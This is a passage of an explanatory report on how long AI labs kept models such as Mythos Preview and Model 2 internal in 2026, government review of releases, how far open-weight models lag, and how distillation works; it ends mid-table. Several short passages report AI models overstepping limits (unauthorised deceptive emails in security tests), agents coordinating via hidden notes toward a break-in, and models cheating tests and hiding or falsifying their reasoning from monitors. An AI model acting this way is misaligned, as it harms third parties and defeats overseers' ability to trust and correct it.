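So withholding the models mostly delayed customers and researchers with small budgets, and did little to slow the leading rivals. Withholding research results seems to have slowed them more. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months earlier. It thinks both delays probably slowed other developers significantly, though it doesn't estimate by how much.

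Google came to a similar view in February 2023, when its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post article from that May. From then on, Google let researchers publish a discovery only after the company had turned it into a product. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reported that by April 2025, Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One researcher there could not imagine the company now publishing its work on the transformer, the 2017 design that GPT-2 and its successors use.

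The developers who matched GPT-3 and Imagen had detailed papers to work from, so these older cases are an uncertain guide to a lab that withholds both its models and its methods. The table also cannot include models that labs built before 2026 and never mentioned, which rivals would not have known to match.

### Models that could not do research

The larger problem with these precedents is that the withheld models did little to speed up their owners' research. GPT-2 could write a plausible news story but couldn't debug a training run, and Google's researchers couldn't use Imagen to design a better image model. These cases therefore provide some evidence about whether rivals suffer without a model, but very little about whether a lab's research speeds up when it uses one.

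If a lab uses a private model to multiply its research speed by m for T months while its followers continue at normal speed, it gains an extra (m − 1) × T months of progress, measured at the normal pace. OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it. If the model had made research 5% faster, an invented figure, the delay would have added about ten days to OpenAI's lead. A multiplier of 2 would have added seven months.

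By 2025, labs showed early signs of using private tools in this way. That August, AI Frontiers reported that AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code, and that Google's engineers had an internal-only coding assistant trained on the company's proprietary data. But the share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much AI speeds up progress, since faster coding doesn't shorten the experiments.

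## Which models were kept from the public in 2026, and why?

In 2026, labs withheld models that their own engineers relied on every day. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used for six weeks before announcing it and then offered to only a small group of outside organisations. OpenAI also delayed models, once at the White House's request. Most of the exact dates come from Anthropic, which has published much more about its unreleased models than its rivals have.

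### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that an early version became available inside the company on 24 February. Training had suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so for the first time Anthropic spent 24 hours testing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, in case it damaged the company's own systems.

The public learned about Claude Mythos by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them, including a draft blog post announcing the model. In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as by far the most powerful model it had developed and warned of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. It also wrote that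 Mythos was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Anthropic confirmed that some early-access customers were already trying the model.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, and said it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. Anthropic attributed the decision largely to the model's hacking ability. Without human help, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's developers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. That ability could help defenders fix the flaws or help attackers break in.

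According to a footnote, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the decision. Anthropic used its own judgment, so outsiders can't check the decision against a threshold the company had set in advance.

Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling weaker models. That spring it released Claude Opus 4.7, which beat models from OpenAI and Google on several important benchmarks. The chart of these results also showed Opus 4.7 trailing Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*. Anthropic could therefore withhold its best model and still sell a very competitive one. Users had been complaining for weeks that the previous model, Opus 4.6, had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic was diverting chips to Mythos. The company denied making any changes to free up chips for Mythos.

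Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to try out safeguards against cyberattacks, which it said would help it work towards a broad release of models like Mythos. It then released Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 says that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. But Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the same day that it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would soon release models with abilities similar to those of Mythos to everyone.

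It did so on 9 June, when Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. Anthropic expected those partners to find Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. So although Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, the gap between internal and public access was 105 days for most kinds of work, about half the seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

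The gap in hacking ability lasted longer, because Fable 5 passed cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. On 1 September, 189 days after staff first used Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which was at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that any customer can use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Opus 5, released on 24 July, also allowed such searches, but it scored well below Fable 5.1 on most hacking tests. This permission does not extend to exploiting the flaws, and in November Anthropic was still reserving its least restricted models for approved organisations.

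### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

The evidence for a safety motive is fairly strong. Anthropic said in April that it wanted better safeguards before a general release, and it released Fable 5 once it had them. By then, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any request, and had not found one. But Britain's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test.

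Independent tests also suggest that the danger was real. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests in July in which the institute gave Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

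Cost probably contributed to the delay. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Even at that price, Anthropic didn't have the capacity to keep Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* said the June models were expensive to run and suggested that Anthropic was subsidising them at first. But cost doesn't explain why Anthropic limited Glasswing partners to cybersecurity work. If cost had been the only problem, the company could have sold Mythos Preview at the higher price to anyone willing to pay.

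Whatever Anthropic's motive for withholding Mythos Preview, it had a better research tool than its competitors could buy. In a separate risk assessment, Anthropic wrote that it used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks it could do largely by itself. No source shows that Anthropic withheld the model to lengthen its lead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes closest to stating such a motive. It attributes the limits on AI-development requests to a concern about "accelerating other AI developers" that might lack adequate safeguards. However, those limits applied to a model that was on sale, and Anthropic did not give this concern as a reason for holding back Mythos Preview.

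### The June export order

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within two weeks of the launch. On a Friday in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that both models were now subject to export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Anthropic would need a licence to provide them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. Late that night, Anthropic said it had to cut off every customer to comply. It called the order a misunderstanding.

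An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, which had alarmed the government. Officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

Political hostility towards Anthropic may also have influenced the order, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company. But the White House soon asked OpenAI to delay a model too, which makes this explanation less convincing.

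Access returned in two steps. Lutnick wrote in a second letter that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", and Mythos 5 came back for a limited group of users. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported this while Fable 5 was still unavailable. An undated notice on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page says the company had restored access to Fable 5. It had probably done so by 24 July, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published that day, calls Fable 5 the company's most capable general-access model. The internal-public gap, measured to Fable 5's permanent return, was longer than 105 days and probably no more than 150.

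In this case a government order was clearly the reason, and it hurt Anthropic commercially. Axios quoted Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank as saying that businesses can't rely on something that could be switched off. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, and their valuations depended on customers around the world adopting their best models.

As Axios described it, though, the order restricted foreign access to the models rather than banning them. Anthropic's American staff could apparently keep using them, while paying customers could not. Read literally, the rule on foreign persons could have applied to some of Anthropic's employees, though Axios doesn't report whether it did. A government can therefore widen the gap between what a lab uses and what it sells, even when the lab wants to sell.

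### GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. The White House asked it to delay the broad rollout of GPT-5.6, and the company decided to release the model in stages. This prompted a public argument among people who usually agreed about AI. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that limiting access to the best American models could undermine the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. Others told Axios they could accept government involvement but wanted clear rules instead of model-by-model decisions.

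The gap between OpenAI's first internal use of GPT-5.6 and its release to every customer can't be calculated, because both dates are unclear. The restriction can't have mattered for much more than three months, because by September OpenAI had put a newer model, Astra, on general sale.

In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic had also given safety as its reason for holding back Mythos.

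Thibault Sottiaux's remark about Astra as a competitive advantage suggests that OpenAI also benefited from having the model to itself, but no source shows that OpenAI delayed the release for that reason.

### The unpublished federal framework

On 4 August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to settle how the government would review new models. The companies accepted a voluntary framework, which the administration does not plan to publish. Outsiders know about the framework only from press reports and unnamed sources.

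According to Nolan, the framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the meeting said the government had not clearly defined either condition. A developer can submit such a model for up to 30 days before release, and the government reportedly wants it as close to launch-ready as possible. A June executive order allows officials to classify the tests that determine which models qualify, and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

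A review could add up to a month to the gap between internal use and public release. It would also start late, because a lab may have been using a nearly finished model for weeks before submitting it. Anthropic, for example, had used Mythos Preview for six weeks when it announced the model.

Under one reported provision, the model would stay in a high-security environment during the review, and the company's own employees would have limited access to it. If the government enforces this strictly, a review would delay the lab's research as well as customers' access, and the lab would gain little from the wait. If staff can keep using the model much as before, the review would give the lab up to 30 more days with a tool that its rivals can't buy.

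Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, so their developers could release without waiting, which may help them catch up. But some people at smaller labs worry that customers will prefer closed models with government approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, objected to the secrecy and argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it.

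The framework is a standing arrangement, so the government has no single restriction to lift. Each review would end within 30 days, and the developer could presumably then release the model, but nobody has published what would happen if officials found a serious problem.

### Model 2

Anthropic's August risk report revealed two more private models, which it called Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Model 2 was somewhat better, and staff found it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks. They used it heavily for coding, generating data and other work it could do with little supervision. Anthropic wrote in the report, as quoted by Axios, "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally."

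How much better Model 2 was depends on the test. Zvi Mowshowitz compares two of its results in his newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which he estimates is about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can do the work of Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suspects that Anthropic didn't bother to give it many general skills.

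Anthropic calls the second test CoBench. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date, and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Model 2 scored well below that, but its advantage was largest in the kind of work that helps a lab build its next model.

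Anthropic told Axios that it trains and tests "many different exploratory versions of models" that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. This is plausible, because preparing a model for sale takes a lot of work, and Anthropic might not want to do that work for a model with only a small general advantage when a successor was almost ready. But its explanation leaves out why a model good enough for heavy daily use inside the company wasn't worth selling.

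Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might also have been kept private because it was too specialised, too dangerous, or too helpful to other developers, but Anthropic has not confirmed any of these guesses. It did not cite a specific danger or the cost of serving customers, and no government order is known to have applied to the model. No source shows that Anthropic withheld Model 2 to lengthen its lead, but the evidence against that motive is weaker than for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic never set out conditions for releasing it and then met them.

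Model 2 is also the closest real case to OpenBrain's private models in *AI 2027*, because Anthropic used it to help build AI and had no plan to sell it. The big difference is that OpenBrain's models have a much larger lead over anything on sale.

Publicly available models may have caught up with Model 2 fairly quickly. In September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a score of about 162 on its capabilities index, 2.5 points above Mythos 5. That is a larger improvement than the 1.5 points reported for Model 2, although the margins of error are much wider than either difference. Fable 5.1, which any customer could buy, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. If it matched Model 2 in general ability, it did so 48 days after 15 July, the latest date that the August risk report covers, though staff may have started using Model 2 well before then. It's less clear whether Fable 5.1 is as good as Model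 2 at Anthropic's own engineering, because the company added problems to CoBench between the two reports and warns against comparing the scores directly.

### How long the gaps lasted

The table lists Mythos Preview's abilities separately because Anthropic made them public at different times. "General sale" means the first release to everyone, without adjusting for the June suspension.

| Capability | First known internal use | General sale | Internal-public gap |
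| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, most work | 24 February | 9 June, through Fable 5 | 105 days |
| Mythos Preview, finding flaws in source code | 24 February | 1 September at the latest, through Fable 5.1 | At most 189 days |
| Mythos Preview, exploiting flaws | 24 February | Still restricted in November | More than eight months |
| GPT-5.6 | Unknown | Unknown, after a staged release | Unknown |
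| Model 2, general ability | 15 July or earlier | Possibly 1 September, through Fable 5.1 | At least 48 days |
| Astra | Unknown | September | Unknown |

The date of first internal use is also a slightly arbitrary starting point. Some Anthropic staff must have worked with Mythos Preview during training, before the company made it widely available internally on 24 February. The figures therefore measure how long a large part of the company had the model before the public did.

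### The November warnings

By late November, the debate inside the labs had shifted from when to release the next model to whether to release it. More than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates told Axios (Mills, 24 November) that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

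Mills's sources worried in November that the labs couldn't control their models, whereas Anthropic had delayed Mythos Preview in April mainly because of what customers might do with it. They blamed this partly on training that rewards models for success on tests, because more capable models get better at cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. They also said the most advanced models had begun to hide their reasoning, or to write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

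Withholding a model doesn't solve either problem, as OpenAI had already found out. In early May, AI agents working with an unreleased OpenAI model struggled with their assigned security tasks. They began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and later used it to share partly working attacks and divide up the work. The episode led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Two OpenAI researchers gave this account at a security conference in August, and Nolan summarises it.

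Neither lab told Mills that it had decided to stop releasing frontier models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that its responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves", and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It added that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

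Other evidence also suggests that Anthropic was willing to slow its own work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a pause of several weeks in some of the riskier training of its unreleased models. Such a pause delays a lab's research, so a company concerned only with its lead would have a reason to avoid it. The pause was only partial, though, and Anthropic resumed most of the training afterwards.

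Mills's report relies on anonymous sources, and employees who are alarmed may be more willing to talk to a reporter than those who aren't. But the number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety and release models too soon. This was their main complaint, and it doesn't fit the idea that the labs were hoarding models to beat competitors.

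Some of them favoured a compromise in which the labs would keep their strongest models internal and offer outsiders products for business, science or mathematics. Like a limited release, this would bring in some revenue while giving rivals less to learn from, so a lab might like it for competitive reasons even if its employees had proposed it for safety.

### What is known about Google

Much less is public about Google. Mills's account of unreleased models covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google took part in the August White House meeting and accepted the framework for reviewing models before release. In 2025, its engineers had a coding assistant that outsiders could not use. None of this shows whether Google had a general-purpose model in 2026 that was much stronger than the ones it sold, or how long it used its models before releasing them.

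Google could have had a similar model without anyone outside the company knowing. Outsiders learned about Model 2 because Anthropic's own policy commits it to publishing regular risk reports that cover its internal models.

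## How far behind are open-weight models?

Published estimates of the lag range from about one to ten months. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tests used and in the rules for deciding when one model has matched another. All the estimates compare models that outsiders could test, so they leave out the time a lab spends using a model before anyone else can.

### Looking backward and looking forward

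To measure the lag, researchers take the best open-weight model available, look up its score on some test, and find out when a closed model first scored that high. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index, an average of benchmark results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, according to yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

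This is a backward-looking lag. A forward-looking lag is the time a follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady rate. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead and has been gaining 2 points a month, while the follower gains 1. The leader was at the follower's current level four months ago, but the follower will need eight months to reach the leader's current level.

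In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) measured the gap both backward and forward from Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July. Kimi K3 scored between two OpenAI models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old. If trends continue, Chinese models as a whole would reach the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Moonshot and Z.ai were each improving faster than that, and at their own rates would reach the same level in late December 2026, a little under nine months after the announcement.

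The figures for future dates are forecasts and can be wrong. In *Prediction*, a post on the startup Doubleword's blog, Dborin forecast that a frontier-level open-weight model would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, still put Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind.

### General capability

The best-documented estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The index chooses the values that best fit all the known results, using roughly this formula:

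expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because model capability and benchmark difficulty share one scale, researchers can compare two models that were evaluated on different benchmarks.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average capability gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. For a while in 2024 there was no measurable gap, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was rated about equal to the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

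In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. This isn't strong evidence that the lag was growing, because four months falls inside the earlier estimate's interval and Epoch AI had also changed its method. The first estimate averaged the lag over levels of capability, while the second averaged it over days. For each day, Epoch AI found the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. At the end of October, the May figure was still Epoch AI's latest for general capability.

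The capability gap may have widened since then. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166 on the index and that two other closed models scored higher. In July, scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's score at 155.5, more than 10 points lower. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in, and another open-weight model may have scored higher than Kimi K3 by October.

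Chinese models have trailed American ones by more than open-weight models have trailed closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four months to 14. The longest lag was for GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the best open-weight models in the early years also included American ones, above all Meta's, which is one reason the Chinese lag was longer. The comparison between countries also used a stricter rule for a match, requiring two models to score within one point of each other.

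The newest figures are for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind on the Progress Index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes this index as an estimate of general capability that uses the same kind of statistics as Epoch AI's index. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, described it as Kimi K3 with further training and expected it to become the top open-weight model.

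Kimi K3.1 Pro fell further behind the leading models on the Intelligence Index after its launch. It scored 55 at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By 4 December its score was 46 or 47, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, as EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported. The test must have changed, since the model hadn't got worse. A recent version of Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations and gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Closed labs had also released stronger models since October. It's unclear how much of the wider gap comes from the harder tests and how much from the new models.

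### Hacking and other specific skills

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability separately. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

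AISI warned that this result could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the much larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

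By October the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its research, puts it six to seven months behind on a cybersecurity version of the capabilities index. Six to seven months before mid-October is March or April, around the time of the jumps AISI described. If GLM-5.3 has not yet matched those jumps, the lag will keep growing until an open-weight model does.

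A model can be months behind and still be dangerous. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. In September, Epoch AI had found a lag of about seven months in a different skill, reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

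### Why the estimates differ

Developers can see the questions in public benchmarks and train their models on similar ones. An analysis of 17 benchmarks from around May 2026 suggests that this greatly affects how far behind open-weight models appear. For each benchmark, it measured the time between the first closed model passing a given score and the first open-weight model doing so. The lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions are mostly secret.

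Tuning may not explain the whole difference. The private benchmarks include more tests of unusual reasoning and long tasks, where open-weight models may be weaker. Testers also often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to some material from one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, which may have raised the scores of closed models. So the private figure could be too high, although the public one is probably too low. Epoch AI also thinks its index understates the gap because of tuning, since the index relies on public results.

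Open-weight models are also closer to the frontier in some skills than in others. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, 24 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested advanced mathematics in depth. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35, but on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, it was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index, which then gave more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It was more than four months behind on Epoch AI's index.

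Benchmarks can also miss what makes a model useful. In the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K3 a higher combined score than Fable 5 but still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it. Scores also leave out price, which can favour open-weight models. For hacking tasks that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 could both reliably solve, AISI calculated a cost per task of $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6, at the developers' advertised prices.

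The estimated lag also depends on what counts as catching up. In its May estimate, Epoch AI allowed for uncertainty in the scores by repeatedly recalculating them from random samples of the data. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. If Epoch AI had required a strictly higher score, its estimate would have been six months instead of four.

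The measured gap also depends on which models are compared. An index can include only models that enough people have tested, so in October 2025 Epoch AI had to leave out several promising open-weight models and noted that this probably made the gap look too large. Many people can't run the best open-weight models, such as the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro, themselves. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card lagged by up to a year.

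Finally, developers release only a few top models a year, so the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to run from 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, to the day of the post. Counted from the same date, the model was only 52 days behind when Moonshot started selling access to it, and 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights.

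| Date | Test | Open-weight models compared | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | General capability (Epoch AI) | Average since January 2023 | 3.5 |
| May 2026 | General capability (Epoch AI) | Average since January 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| About May 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | Leading models | 4 to 6 |
| About May 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | Leading models | 8 to 10 |
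| July 2026 | Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| July 2026 | General capability (scaling01) | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| October 2026 | Hacking (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | General capability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

### Is the lag shrinking?

Estimates of the trend differ. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each one. In the first era, this took until July 2024. In the second, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview, it took 8.5 months. In the third, it took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, or six months to match GPT-5.2.

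This result rests on only three data points and depends on where the eras begin and which benchmarks represent them. It also measures how long open-weight models take to match an era's first model, while the closed labs keep improving theirs. For example, an open-weight model passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

yaroslavvb also finds a shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index, from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. But the analysis of 17 benchmarks finds that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Open-weight models have probably gained ground on the coding and agent tasks that developers now compete on, but the evidence doesn't show that they have gained ground across the board.

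### Adding the time before release

To find how far open-weight models are behind what the labs have internally, one has to add the internal-public gap. Suppose a lab first uses a capability internally on date I and puts it on general sale on date P, and an open-weight model matches it on date O. Then:

O − I = (O − P) + (P − I)

The first term on the right is the public lag, and the second is the internal-public gap.

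The internal-public gap for Mythos Preview was 105 days, or about 3.5 months, from 24 February 2026 to the release of Fable 5 on 9 June. If an open-weight model had matched Fable 5 four months later, around 9 October, in line with Epoch AI's May estimate, the lag behind Anthropic's staff would have been about 7.5 months, nearly twice the public lag. Under the stricter six-month rule, the lag behind staff would have been about 9.5 months.

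The Progress Index allows a rough check. If Raschka's figures put Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Fable 5.1, an open-weight model had reached Fable 5's level by 4 November at the latest, 253 days (a little over eight months) after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview.

The sum is only approximate, partly because the gap between internal availability and public release differs from model to model. Epoch AI's four months is an average for early 2026, when open-weight models were catching up with closed models that predate Mythos. Labs have not published when most of those closed models became available internally. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after it finished training the model, so adding the 3.5-month Mythos gap to every estimate would be wrong.

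It's also easy to count the same weeks twice. scaling01 dates Mythos Preview from its limited release on 7 April. If the public lag is measured from that date, only the 42 days before it should be added, not the full 105. The risk of double counting is greatest for hacking, because AISI was already testing Mythos Preview in April, while ordinary customers had to wait much longer for the same ability.

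Open-weight developers also use their models before they publish them. This makes no difference to someone waiting to download a model, but a comparison of what Anthropic's staff and Moonshot's staff can use on the same day should subtract Moonshot's own delay. That delay includes the 12 days between the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the release of its weights, plus any internal use before launch, which outsiders can't see. scaling01 suggests that American labs' more thorough safety testing could add about another month to the measured lag.

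Even the corrected figure doesn't measure how good the labs' best private models are. A backward-looking lag depends only on when a lab passed the level that open-weight models have now. scaling01 left the July figure for Kimi K3 unchanged after estimating a score for Mythos Preview, because Kimi K3 was far below that score. A much stronger private model would immediately widen the capability gap and lengthen the forward-looking lag, but it would affect the backward-looking lag only when an open-weight model reached its level. If the lab had never sold anything that good, there would be no release date to count from, so outsiders would need the lab to tell them when it first had the model.

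## How much do followers gain from the leaders' released models?

Withholding a model can slow followers only to the extent that they depend on it. They lose access to the model's answers and its help with research, but withholding it does much less to stop other spillovers, such as published papers, staff moving between labs, and proof that something can be done.

Followers need these spillovers because they have far fewer chips. Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. Epoch AI doubts that such companies can make up the difference by inventing better methods faster, because that takes many experiments, which also need chips, and because the leading American labs pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does.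 The essay therefore looks at what followers can borrow from the leaders.

### How distillation works

RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* gives two meanings of distillation. In the technical sense, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, because its API doesn't reveal all those probabilities. In the everyday sense, which this dispute is about, the student just trains on text that the teacher has written. That takes four steps:

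1. Collect prompts, often about a million of them, such as maths problems and programming tasks.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them.
3. Throw out answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. Train the student to predict the remaining answers, one token at a time.

In the last step, for a prompt x and a teacher's answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this sum:

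loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Here p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote next. The loss is low when the student would probably have written the same answer.

Distillation doesn't take much data by the standards of AI training. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total, to distill its reasoning model R1 into smaller models. A large model's initial training uses trillions of tokens.

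A closed model's reasoning is the hard part to get because labs usually hide it or show only a summary, so distillers look for ways to make the model write it out. They can also use the model to grade a student model's work or to invent new tasks for the student.

After distillation, a developer usually continues with reinforcement learning. The student attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The student has to generate these attempts itself, so a leader's model cannot supply them. Much of the disagreement about distillation is over how much of a model's ability comes from this later stage.

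### What students learn from a teacher

DeepSeek's experiment shows how well distillation can work and where it works less well. The company trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba, on R1's answers. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME (a competition for strong high-school students), MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
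| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
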